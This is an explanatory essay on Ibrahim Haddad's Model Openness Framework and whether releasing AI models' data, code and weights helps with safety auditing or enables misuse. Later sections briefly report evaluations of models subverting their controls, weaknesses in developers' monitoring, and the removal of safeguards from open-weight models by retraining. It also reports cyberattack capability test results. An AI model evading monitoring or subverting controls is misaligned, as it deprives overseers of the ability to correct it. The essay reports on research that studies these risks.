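# Ibrahim Haddad on how model openness bears on AI safety and transparency

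## Who is Ibrahim Haddad, and what does he count as an open model?

Ibrahim Haddad is a computer scientist and open source executive who led the AI and data work of the Linux Foundation, the non-profit organisation that hosts Linux and many other open source projects. He argues that developers earn trust in an AI model by publishing the data, code and documents behind it, because outsiders can then check the developer's results and build a similar model. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024), which Haddad wrote with six others, ranks AI models by how much of this material developers release and under what licences. The subject bears on AI safety because developers call very different releases "open", and outsiders' ability to inspect a model depends on which parts are released.

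Haddad came to Linux in 1992 as a student in Lebanon, according to Batakji's *Alumnus Ibrahim Haddad on Open Source, Inquiring Minds*. Ericsson Research hired him while he was still a doctoral student at Concordia University in Montreal, and he later worked at Open Source Development Labs, Motorola, Palm, Hewlett-Packard and Samsung. In December 2018 the Linux Foundation (2018) listed him as its Director of Research, and by February 2019 he was executive director of its LF Deep Learning Foundation, according to a Linux Foundation announcement. In October 2020 that group, by then called LF AI, merged with a big-data organisation to form LF AI & Data (Linux Foundation, 2020), which Haddad went on to lead. He was also the first executive director of the PyTorch Foundation, according to eeNews Europe. That foundation dates from 2022 and looks after PyTorch, a software library on which many AI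 companies build their models. Matt White, lead author of the framework paper, took over there in June 2024 (PyTorch Foundation, 2024). Haddad has since left the Linux Foundation. An undated speaker biography, OpenForum Europe's *Dr. Ibrahim Haddad*, lists him as Head of Infotainment at Volvo Cars. His writing on openness therefore dates from years when his job was to promote open source AI.

### What a developer can release

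A developer who makes a language model starts with data, often text gathered from the web. Preprocessing code cleans the data and splits it into pieces a computer can handle. The developer also writes an architecture, the code that defines which calculations the model performs and in what order. Training code then runs the data through the architecture many times, adjusting the model's weights a little each time. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that determine how the finished model behaves. The developer saves copies of them, known as checkpoints, during training. Testing the model requires evaluation code and evaluation data, such as exam questions, and produces results. The developer then describes the work in a technical report or research paper and in two shorter documents: a model card, on the model's uses, tests and risks, and a data card, on what the dataset contains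 and where it came from.

According to White and colleagues, most developers who publish a model release only its architecture and final weights. Anyone can download such an open-weight model, run it and train it further. But they can't check whether a particular document was in the training data, rerun the training, or tell whether a model with a high test score had already seen the questions. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source software, similarly warns in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* that people who build on a model without its data or code may be unable to audit or secure it fully. About 200 models account for nearly half of all downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, so the choices of a few developers affect many products.

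"Openwashing" means calling a model open source while withholding key components or restricting its use. White and colleagues report that some developers forbid users to train other models on their model's outputs, and some require users to negotiate a new licence once a certain condition is met. Other developers simply neglect to include a licence. By the paper's figures, 64.67% of the models and 72.13% of the datasets on Hugging Face have none, which leaves users unsure whether they have any rights to them.

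Haddad gave his own account of the trouble at AI_dev, a developer conference that the Linux Foundation held in Paris on 19 and 20 June 2024. The Open Source Initiative's *Highlights from AI_dev Paris* summarises the five problems in his opening talk:

- People have no shared understanding of what openness in AI means.
- Developers put open source software licences on things that are not software.
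- Developers impose many different restrictions, including acceptable use policies, which list what users may not do with a model.
- Few people understand the licences or what they imply for an AI model.
- Developers release only some of a model's components.

The first four concern words and licences, and the last concerns how much a developer publishes. Software licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 grant rights over code, but weights are data, and White and colleagues note that most such licences do not address a user's right to change and redistribute weights. They worry that a developer could wait until a model is widely used and then demand royalties, and no court has ruled on the issue.

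### How the framework ranks a release

Haddad presented the Model Openness Framework (MOF) in Paris as the remedy. It separates completeness from openness, which the word "open" usually conflates. Completeness is how many of the components made in developing a model the developer releases. Openness is whether those components carry licences that let anyone use, study, change and share them. Weights released alone under a free licence are open, though the release is far from complete. Even a complete release is not open if the developer forbids commercial use.

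Each component is either open or not, and one whose licence bans particular uses is not. The three classes measure how complete a release is, counting only its open components. Class I is the highest, and a developer must supply every component a class requires to reach it. The right-hand column below comes from *Practical Tools for Facilitating Openness in AI R&D*, a seminar talk by Osborne (2025), one of the paper's co-authors.

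| Class | What the developer releases | What others can then do |
|---|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Architecture; final weights; technical report; evaluation results; model card; data card; sample outputs (optional) | Use, change and redistribute the model; fine-tune it; build products on it |
| II, Open Tooling | All of Class III, plus training, validation and testing code; inference code, which runs the finished model; evaluation code; evaluation data; supporting libraries and tools | Understand the training process; check benchmark claims |
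| I, Open Science | All of Class II, plus research paper; datasets; preprocessing code; intermediate checkpoints; model metadata (optional) | Audit the model from end to end; reproduce a similar one; explore the data |

That makes seven components, then five more, then another five, for 17 in all. White and colleagues write 16 in some places, and so does *The MOF in a Nutshell*, an unsigned post by Haddad's foundation, LF AI & Data. This is probably because the paper's list of acceptable licences counts the weights once, while its list of classes counts final and intermediate checkpoints separately. The post makes a more serious mistake when it says that Class II includes "key datasets". In the paper, the only data that Class II adds is evaluation data. Readers of the post could wrongly suppose that a Class II model has to come with some of its training data.

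Suppose a small laboratory releases a language model called Tern. It publishes the weights, architecture, technical report, evaluation results and model card under suitable open licences, but no data card. People can download Tern and use it as they please, but the MOF requires a data card, so the release has no class and does not count as open. If the laboratory adds the card, Tern moves to Class III. If it also releases the training, inference and evaluation code, the test data, and the tools it wrote for its own use, Tern moves to Class II, and outsiders can rerun the tests and compare their scores with the published ones. For Class I, the laboratory must also release the datasets, the preprocessing code, a full research paper, and checkpoints from key stages of training with their log files.

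The order is rigid, so if the laboratory had published its whole training set early but kept back its evaluation code, Tern would have stayed in Class III, level with models whose data nobody outside has seen. For someone looking for private information or biased material in the data, that Class III release would be more useful than an ordinary Class II one. White and colleagues say they preferred classes to a calculated index because developers can see from them which essential components to release next. That is a fair reason, but the class is a poor guide for an auditor who needs one particular component. The auditor would do better to read the list of what the developer released.

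Some requirements are more flexible than the table suggests. A developer may include evaluation results in the report or the model card instead of reporting them separately, and may replace the research paper with a sufficiently detailed technical report. Test data that is already widely available may be left out if the documents include the test's name and version. The developer may also link to raw datasets online instead of supplying copies, as long as the preprocessing code is included.

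### Haddad's own two definitions

The framework is joint work, but Haddad alone signed a post for LF AI & Data that defines two terms. The post is undated, but he almost certainly wrote it between March 2024, when the MOF was first published, and 28 October 2024, when the OSI released its definition of open source AI. He builds on the MOF in the post and says the OSI is still working on its definition.

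Haddad defines an "open source AI model" as one that includes the architecture in source code form, the weights, and information about the training data. The licences must let anyone use, study, distribute, sell, copy and modify all of it without restriction. An "open science AI model" also includes the training data, the full code, the configuration files and the written research, licensed so that anyone can freely build a similar model.

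Haddad calls his definitions an extension of the MOF but does not match them to its classes. An open source AI model roughly corresponds to Class III and an open science AI model to Class I, while nothing corresponds to Class II. A developer who released Tern's weights and architecture with a page on the training data, but no test results, would meet Haddad's definition of an open source AI model but not Class III, which requires evaluation results and a model card. For an open science AI model, Haddad does not mention intermediate checkpoints, which Class I requires, but he does require a licence to the training data. The MOF is less clear on that point.

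He argues for the fuller release because it lets researchers validate findings and the community scrutinise how a model was developed. Yet he applied the lower standard in his own organisation. The post tells developers that model projects in the LF AI & Data community will have to meet the requirements for an open source AI model, so a project there could withhold its training data.

After two years of work, the OSI reached a similar position on data. Its Open Source AI Definition requires information about training data but does not require developers to publish the data itself. BigDATAwire's *OSI Open AI Definition Stops Short of Requiring Open Data* (2024) predicts that someone will eventually have to fill this gap. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, welcomed the definition and noted its acknowledgement that sharing full datasets can be hard. At the Paris conference, speakers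 from the Digital Public Goods Alliance, which promotes open technology for development, had earlier argued that open data was desirable but should not be a condition, partly because of the legal uncertainty around sharing data.

Haddad's "open source AI model" and the OSI's definition both accept a description of the training data. The OSI also requires the model itself and the source code used to develop the system, and all these materials, including the description, must be good enough for someone to recreate a substantially equivalent system. Haddad requires only the architecture as code at this level and reserves reproduction for the open science AI model. He also does not specify how detailed the information about the data must be, so a developer could write only "publicly available web text". The OSI's standard is stricter, and it probably carries more weight, since the OSI is also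 the steward of the older definition for software, a standing that Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward* calls special. The two efforts were not really rivals. Ofer Hermoni, who founded LF AI & Data, told the Paris audience that the MOF's list of components had served as the basis for the OSI's definition.

### Weak points in the measure

Developers rather than a central authority classify models under the MOF, usually with the Model Openness Tool, a website whose official launch Haddad announced in Paris. The developer picks a licence for each component from a menu, and the tool treats any component left blank as unreleased. It then produces a class and a badge to display beside the model. Users who think a developer has misdescribed a model can file a dispute or complain to whoever hosts it. White and colleagues acknowledge that this system relies on honesty, and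 the only penalty they mention for a false claim is damage to the developer's reputation. That may work for a famous model with thousands of curious users. It's harder to see who would check an obscure one, and Osborne says people upload about 5,000 models to Hugging Face a day.

A model can legitimately earn a class with thin documentation. The paper requires that a data card exist and carry an open licence, but it only recommends what the card should describe. The same holds for the model card. A laboratory could therefore move Tern from no class to Class III with a data card a few lines long. A high class also does not mean that a model is safe, since safety testing is outside the paper's scope.

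White and colleagues contradict themselves on the licence for training data. Their table of acceptable licences allows datasets under any licence or none. The description of Class I repeats this, and the section on components accepts copyrighted data too. But the paper's list of limitations states that the MOF requires data to be under an open licence. The permissive rule is probably the real one, since three passages support it and only one contradicts it. It is also more practical, because developers who train on web text seldom own the rights to it. However, it means a Class I model may come with data that outsiders can read but have no clear right to copy or reuse. An auditor might still be able to search the data for personal details, but someone who wanted to train a similar model on it could run into legal trouble, even though Class I is mainly meant to make reproduction possible.

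The scheme is also hard to use. In his September 2025 talk, Osborne, by then a senior researcher at the Linux Foundation, called it complicated for developers, who must find a suitable licence for each component, put licence files throughout the release and submit the model to the tool to generate a summary file. He said it was hard on users too, because most of them do not understand what the licences imply, and a release contains so many that a developer could change one without anybody noticing.

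The Linux Foundation's response is OpenMDW, a single licence for a whole model release, dated 23 April 2025. It grew out of the effort to put the MOF into practice, according to the PyTorch Foundation's *The Open Source Legacy and AI's Licensing Challenge*. One file at the top of the release covers the weights, code, data and documents. The licence grants rights under copyright, patent, database and trade secret law, which addresses the doubt about applying software licences to weights. Users must keep the licence text and the notices of origin, and they lose their rights if they start a patent suit over the model. They may use the model's outputs however they like.

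OpenMDW removes much of the paperwork that Osborne described. It doesn't change the terms on data that belongs to somebody else, so a developer who passes on third-party text must still follow them. It also covers only what the developer chooses to include and sets no minimum. If the laboratory had put OpenMDW on Tern's first release, which had no data card, Tern would still not have qualified for a class.

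## Does full openness make models easier to check?

Haddad argues that releasing everything behind a model lets outsiders reproduce the work, find bias in it, audit it for safety, and so trust it with good reason. In his post for LF AI & Data, he writes mostly about reproduction and trust, describing closer scrutiny by the community as "thereby fostering trust". He touches on bias only in promising more "unbiased" systems, and he doesn't mention safety. The argument about auditing for harm comes from the jointly written MOF paper.

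Haddad had made a slightly different argument on an October 2022 panel, where he summed up the value of open source as "transparency". He said it could help with fairness, robustness against tampering, explainability and lineage, according to the Open Source Initiative's transcript, *Open Source software started in academic circles, and AI is not different*. By lineage he meant knowing where data and models came from and who changed them, and being able to get the same results from the same data. His Linux Foundation report that year, *Artificial Intelligence and Data in Open Source*, lists the same four problems and adds data and governance, according to the technology blogger Irving Wladawsky-Berger, who quotes it at length.

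But in 2022 Haddad was mainly talking about open source tools. One of Wladawsky-Berger's examples is AI Fairness 360, a package of bias measures that a bank could run on a model it keeps private. The Linux Foundation's unsigned summary of the report, *AI is better with open source* (2022), counts more than 300 critical software projects and acknowledges that proprietary datasets will continue to exist. A case for full openness would have to support releasing the models themselves, not just the tools for testing them.

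### Reproducing results

A Class II release lets others rerun the developer's tests and catch false reporting. But rerunning the tests doesn't reveal whether the model was trained on the test questions, because everyone will get the same inflated score. To find that out, someone has to search the training data, which the MOF requires developers to release only in Class I.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, did such a search on Olmo 3. Ai2, the American non-profit that makes the Olmo family of language models, publishes its training data and code along with the weights. The researchers looked for "semantic duplicates", training items that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. They took all the data from the later stages of training, which turn a raw model into an assistant, plus a random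 1% of the much larger body of text from the first stage. Software converted this material, about 260 gigabytes, into lists of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers. For each programming question, another language model then judged whether the closest matches posed the same problem, and the researchers checked its judgement by hand on 190 items.

Every question in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, had at least one duplicate. So did 76% of the questions from CodeForces, a harder set. The researchers probably undercounted duplicates, since the judge missed some and the search skipped 99% of the first-stage text. Ai2 had tried to filter out test questions, but when the researchers ran its filter on the confirmed duplicates, it removed 5.83% of the CodeForces ones and 0.10% of the MBPP ones. They also found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of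 logic puzzles on which Ai2 reports Olmo's score. The Olmo team has since fixed that error.

Finding duplicates doesn't prove that they raise scores, so the researchers ran a second experiment. They chose MuSR, a set of reasoning problems for which they had found no duplicates in Olmo's data, and trained three models on 10,000 examples each. In one version they replaced 500 of the examples with reworded copies of half the MuSR questions, four per question, the rate they had estimated from MBPP. They then tested the models on the other half, which had not been copied. The contaminated models scored 9.9 to 11.4 percentage points higher than models trained on clean data.

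Olmo's result is the least reliable of the three. Halfway through training there was no difference on the unseen questions, and part of the final gap arose because the clean model got worse. In a separate experiment, training on reworded copies of MBPP questions raised Olmo's score on a different programming test from 55.3% to 67.0%, so some of the apparent contamination may be real learning. Still, the effect on MuSR appeared in all three models, and it makes a rising benchmark score weaker evidence of progress than it seems.

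The other two models were versions of Qwen, whose weights are public but whose training data is not. The researchers could use the weights to measure how duplicates affect Qwen, but they couldn't find out how many duplicates were already in its training data. A written description of the data, which is all Haddad requires of an "open source AI model", would not have helped much either. Ai2 believed it had filtered out the test questions, so an honest data card would have contained the same mistake.

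This supports Haddad's claim that full openness lets others validate findings. It doesn't test his stronger claim that they can replicate a model's development, because nobody retrained Olmo 3. Even reading the data took substantial resources. The conversion into numbers took about two days on eight high-end AI chips, and the researchers lacked the resources to process the full first-stage text. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) lists intermediate checkpoints among the materials the researchers used, but the main experiments start from the base model and the finished assistant.

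### Finding bias

Ai2 also cites research on demographic bias in clinical uses of Olmo. It writes that a fully open model was "essential" in all its examples, but that seems to be wrong for the bias research.

It apparently refers to *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025), in which Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues asked an earlier model, OLMo-7B-Instruct, to invent 1,000 patients for each of several diseases. Women made up 94% of the invented patients with multiple sclerosis, compared with about 76% of real patients in the United States. For sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, the figures were 98% and 64%.

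The researchers then looked for where the model represents a patient's sex. Each layer of a model produces intermediate numbers, called activations, as it processes text. The researchers gave the model the sentence "The patient is Male", copied the activations that the last word produced in layer 18, and inserted them while the model was writing about a patient with multiple sclerosis. When they at least doubled the strength of the copied activations, every patient the model invented was male, and the text stayed fluent. Race was harder to locate because the relevant activations were spread over several layers.

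They used the same method to test a medical judgement. They took 1,000 summaries about women with anxiety from real hospital records and asked the model whether each patient was at risk of depression. To test the effect of gender, they replaced words such as "she" with "patient" and set the sex only through the model's activations. The model predicted a risk 3.5 percentage points more often for women than for men. When they set race in the same way, it predicted a risk 8.25 points more often for Black patients than for white ones, though that figure varied a lot with the wording of the question.

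All of this could be done with the architecture and final weights, which any open-weight model provides, and without Olmo's training data. Some of it didn't even need the weights. When the researchers stated the patient's race in the question, the gap was 4.3 points in the same direction, and earlier researchers had found similar exaggeration in GPT-4, a closed model, by asking it for example patients. Access to the weights is still useful, because questions alone can miss things. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) compares models' answers with their internal representations and concludes that tests of answers underestimate the demographic associations in those representations.

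White and colleagues also list among the benefits of the MOF that released training data can help people trace a bias to its source. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) examines a model trained on hospital notes and concludes that its bias comes mostly from amplification inside the model, not from the notes. Separating those two causes requires knowing what the notes contain. The notes are not public in Haddad's sense, because researchers must complete a course and sign an agreement to get them. For sensitive data, that kind of controlled access may be enough for an audit.

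Openness also can't settle what counts as bias. Doctors diagnose depression more often in women and in Black adults, so a model that predicts higher risk for them could be copying unfair practice, reflecting a real difference, or both. Haddad recognised the difficulty on the 2022 panel, saying that researchers and policymakers in China, Japan, Europe and the US would give "seven, eight different answers" if asked what ethical AI is.

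### Auditing for harm

White and colleagues argue that outsiders can audit public data and models for harms and then notify the developer. The best-known case involves LAION-5B, a dataset of nearly six billion web image links with captions, which the German non-profit LAION released in March 2022. Developers used parts of it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion.

In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that some of the links led to images of child sexual abuse. LAION had published a score for how likely each linked image was to be unsafe. Thiel used the scores to pick out candidates and checked them with PhotoDNA, Microsoft software that recognises known abuse images by a digital fingerprint, so nobody had to look at them. Thiel found 3,226 suspected entries,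 and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. LAION withdrew the dataset that month. In August 2024 it published a version without 2,236 links that matched lists from child protection groups and Stanford.

The audit depended on the released dataset, including LAION's own safety scores. A company that had collected the same images in private could have trained on them without any outsider finding out. But publication had also spread the material, because anyone who used the list to download images in bulk was likely to store illegal ones. LAION could not recall the copies people had already made or the models they had already trained. For this sort of content, checking before release would have been much better.

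The delay is a problem for the audit argument too. The links were public for about 21 months before Thiel's report, even though Abeba Birhane and two colleagues had given a warning in 2021, when they found pornography and images of rape in LAION's previous, smaller dataset. White and colleagues cite the XZ attack of 2024, in which somebody hid a backdoor in a compression tool used on many Linux systems, as evidence that open communities catch faults quickly. But one engineer caught it, after noticing that logins had become slightly slow, and the files had been public for weeks. Publishing the material makes an audit possible, but somebody still has to do the audit, and the developer then has to act on the findings, as LAION and the Olmo team both did.

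White and colleagues leave AI safety, including bias, fairness and trustworthiness, out of the MOF's scope. They also exclude performance testing, security, privacy and red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its failures). They concede that the MOF's classes do not reflect how a model functions, and that harms "remain a concern".

This is consistent with the audit argument. A class records what material an auditor would have, and the audit could still find serious problems. The imaginary Tern could reach Class I with thousands of links to illegal images in its training set, and an auditor would be well placed to find them. Tern's developer would have to publish test results, but the MOF leaves the choice of tests open, so accuracy scores would be enough, with nothing on bias or toxicity. A buyer who took Class I for a safety rating would be badly misled. The mistake is easy to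 make because the paper's introduction promises a more "trustworthy ecosystem" and only the section on limits puts trustworthiness out of scope.

### Earning trust

The claim about trust depends on the whole release being public, so that anyone who doubts an auditor's finding can repeat the check. Ai2 likewise argues that trust comes from letting independent researchers examine the evidence instead of relying on a developer's assurances. Neither Ai2 nor Haddad offers evidence that people trust open models more, and openness may well somewhat reduce trust in a developer. Spiesberger and colleagues could find the contamination in Olmo 3 only because Ai2 had published the data. They warn that if readers conclude Olmo is unusually contaminated, this would create "a perverse incentive against transparency".

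The companies with the strongest models keep them closed and have started to offer selected outsiders private access instead. One of these outsiders is METR, a non-profit that evaluates the dangers of advanced AI. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it and did neither, though METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented.

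METR agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. It found the report far from adequate to rule out misalignment. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. So private access, even on these narrow terms, corrected the impression given by the public evidence.

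The terms then improved. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk team, and gave up its veto over what they publish, according to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026). It kept a right to redact. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators were free to say that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own early warning threshold. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but can't assess it themselves.

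OpenAI followed in November 2026, announcing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The Chinese news site TMTPost (2026) reports that the assessors may examine internal models, source code and training data. Each organisation has a defined task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing the company's alignment tests. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo has secured the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's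 *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive.

Private access can reveal things that full openness would not. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release, and that these risks depend on whether the company monitors every use and how it responds to warning signs. None of the MOF's 17 components is a record of internal use or monitoring, so a developer could reach Class I without disclosing either.

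On the other hand, outsiders can't repeat a private audit. Anyone who doubts the figures for Olmo 3 can download the data, search it again and publish the results without Ai2's approval. But readers who doubt METR's conclusions about Anthropic have to take METR's word for the redacted evidence. They are trusting an evaluator that Anthropic let in rather than Anthropic itself, which is an improvement, though a smaller one than Haddad has in mind. Private access does ensure that somebody examines the evidence. Anthropic gave METR's team hardware and a place to work, whereas the researchers who searched Olmo's data covered only 1% of the first-stage text because of their limited budget.

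## Does openness make misuse harder to prevent?

Anyone who can download a model to audit it can also download it to do harm. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can watch for suspicious requests, block the people who send them and improve its safeguards at any time. A developer who publishes weights can do none of this for the copies people have taken. As Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues note in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), the developer can stop offering a model but can't revoke existing copies, and it sees nothing of what users do on their own machines. Users can also retrain a model until it stops refusing harmful requests. Hugging Face already hosts thousands of copies whose safeguards somebody has deliberately removed, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

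Open source software is a poor guide to preventing misuse of open models. When somebody finds a flaw in Linux, the maintainers publish a fix and users have good reason to install it, but a person misusing a model would rather keep the old version.

### What Haddad and his co-authors say

White and colleagues give the matter one paragraph. They name disinformation, illegal content and security vulnerabilities as risks of open models, and repeat Kapoor's points about recall and monitoring. They then cite a review, *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), which argues that the benefits outweigh the risks and encourages developers to open their training and evaluation data as well as their models. White and colleagues don't quite adopt that conclusion. They call the balance between benefits and risks "a critical challenge" and don't take the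 question further in the rest of the paper.

The review is also weaker support now than it was in 2024. Eiras and colleagues define the near to medium term as the period when models are about as capable as those of spring 2024, and the long term as the period when they are stronger. *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024), a companion paper by the same team, argues for "responsible open sourcing" only in the near to medium term. The models of late 2026 are far stronger, so the companion paper's case does not cover them. The review's case covers stronger models too, but Eiras and colleagues made it before those models existed.

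Haddad does not seem to have said anything about misuse under his own name. Neither his post on the two definitions nor the Open Source Initiative's summary of his Paris talk discusses it. Others in his circle have taken a position, including Brian Behlendorf of the Linux Foundation, who signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. According to the statement, malicious people can abuse open models, but public access and scrutiny make technology safer. Haddad is not among the 82 people named at the top of the statement, and saying that he agrees with it would be a guess.

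### Marginal risk

People can misuse almost any tool, so the fact that someone could misuse a model doesn't settle whether to release it. What matters is marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what existing tools and models already allow. Kapoor and colleagues break the assessment into six steps. One of their examples is the automated search for flaws in software:

1. Identify the threat. Lone hackers, small groups or states use a model to find flaws in software they want to break into.
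2. Establish the risk without open models. Attackers already have automated search tools, some of them free. They need to find only one flaw, while defenders have to worry about all of them.
3. Establish the existing defences. Organisations layer their protections so that a single flaw isn't enough, search their own code, and pay outsiders who report problems.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had automated the search with an open model.
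5. Ask how easily defenders can adapt. They can run the same models on their own code, and they have better access to their own systems than an attacker does.
6. State the assumptions. Defenders must keep their better access to the best tools and actually use them, and stronger models must not greatly change the balance between attack and defence.

They concluded that the marginal risk was low. Using the same steps, they reached the opposite conclusion about sexual images of real people made without consent, because people had already used open image models to make such pictures in large numbers and plausible defences were hard to find. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. They therefore concluded that, in general, researchers didn't yet know the marginal risk of open models.

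The answer also depends on what the open model is compared with. Compared with a closed model, it adds the misuse that the closed model's owner would have blocked, though Kapoor and colleagues warn that such blocking can fail too. It may add very little to the risk from open models that people already have. OpenAI used this second comparison for gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in 2025. The company retrained the model for malicious tasks under controlled conditions and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Özcan and colleagues object that the baseline shifts with each release. If every developer compares a new model only with the last release, small increases in risk can add up to a large one that nobody assessed.

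### How far behind are open-weight models?

The capability gap between open and closed models matters because the companies behind closed models keep their safeguards in place. As open-weight models get closer to closed ones in capability, they give attackers more of the skills that a closed model's owner would try to withhold.

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that scored close to the leading American models on popular benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). It was much further behind at hacking. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested how far models could get towards a working attack using each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run code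 of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

The institutes also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders and the model began with a foothold inside it. The closed models completed the attack more often, but the testers had disabled their safeguards, which remain in the public versions. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

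Three months later the gap looked smaller. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and said it would publish the weights by 4 November. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the model solved 81% of the tasks, up from 33.3% for Kimi K3. Moonshot says the model is still behind the best closed models at this.

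The "low" rating from 2024 is therefore out of date for hacking. It depended on the absence of known cases and on an assumption that stronger models would not upset the balance, but open-weight models can now carry out parts of an attack by themselves. That doesn't prove that the harm outweighs the good. Moonshot argues that open-weight models let more organisations check and secure their own software, including neglected old systems. This is Kapoor's fifth step, and it is a serious argument, but it holds only if the owners of those old systems secure them before attackers exploit them.

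### What data and code add

Haddad wants developers to release more than weights, which could in principle carry more risk than an open-weight release but probably adds little for most kinds of misuse. Anyone with the weights can already run and retrain the model with free tools, while someone with only the data and code must pay to train it. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices. Intermediate checkpoints, which Class I of the MOF requires, are a little more worrying because those saved before safety training have no safeguards to remove.

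Training data matters more when it contains dangerous technical knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a developer can protect an open-weight model by keeping such knowledge out of its training data. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained two or more terms from a list based on about 24,000 documents on sensitive biology. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a short final stage. A less strict version used a small language model to recheck the documents flagged in the final stage and keep those it judged harmless, which lowered the share removed there to 4.96%. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

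The researchers trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without the filters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They tested the models with questions on biology that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. On the version of the test that was hardest to pass by guessing, the filtered models did no better than chance. On subjects outside biology, they did no worse than the unfiltered models.

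The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models still resisted relearning it after 10,000 training steps, while safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very many, and the whole attempt took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. They think an attacker's main obstacle would be finding good enough text, since the documents and tests they borrowed had cost more than $200,000 to produce.

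Filtering has clear limits. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, and none of the defences the researchers tried held when they both supplied such information and retrained the model. Filtering also seems to work for precise facts but not for behaviour such as abusive language. The models tested were small and weak even by 2025 standards, so the result may not carry over to a model the size of Kimi K3.

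This research raises a problem for full openness, which can expose the documents that filtering removes. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and code but withheld the documents they had filtered out. The MOF's Class I requires the preprocessing code, which would include any such filter, and White and colleagues recommend releasing the data from both before and after processing. A developer who followed that recommendation would publish the removed documents, supplying text that is otherwise hard to find. The MOF does not require this, and it allows developers to document limits on sharing sensitive data. A developer could therefore release the filtered training set and describe what the filter removed. Even then, someone with the filter and the original public data could work out roughly what was missing.

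On the other hand, publishing the filtered data would let outsiders check the filter. O'Brien and colleagues point out that several leading developers mention filtering harmful material but don't say precisely what they removed, how much, or how well it worked. The filter Ai2 used to keep test questions out of Olmo 3 missed most of the reworded copies. A filter for dangerous biology could fail in the same way, and without the data nobody outside the company would know.

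### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot has tried the same idea on a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Before release, it removed material on cyberattacks from the training text and from the tasks used for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot kept the model's general coding skills and did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

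In Moonshot's test of exploiting software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, and a similar version without the cuts solved 90.5%. The released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over Kimi K3. One likely reason the cuts didn't remove more is that Moonshot started them late. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, infers that the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training, so it would still have anything the base had already learned about hacking. Another likely reason is that breaking into software draws on ordinary programming ability, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Sensitive biology is easier to leave out because a model learns it from a small share of its documents.

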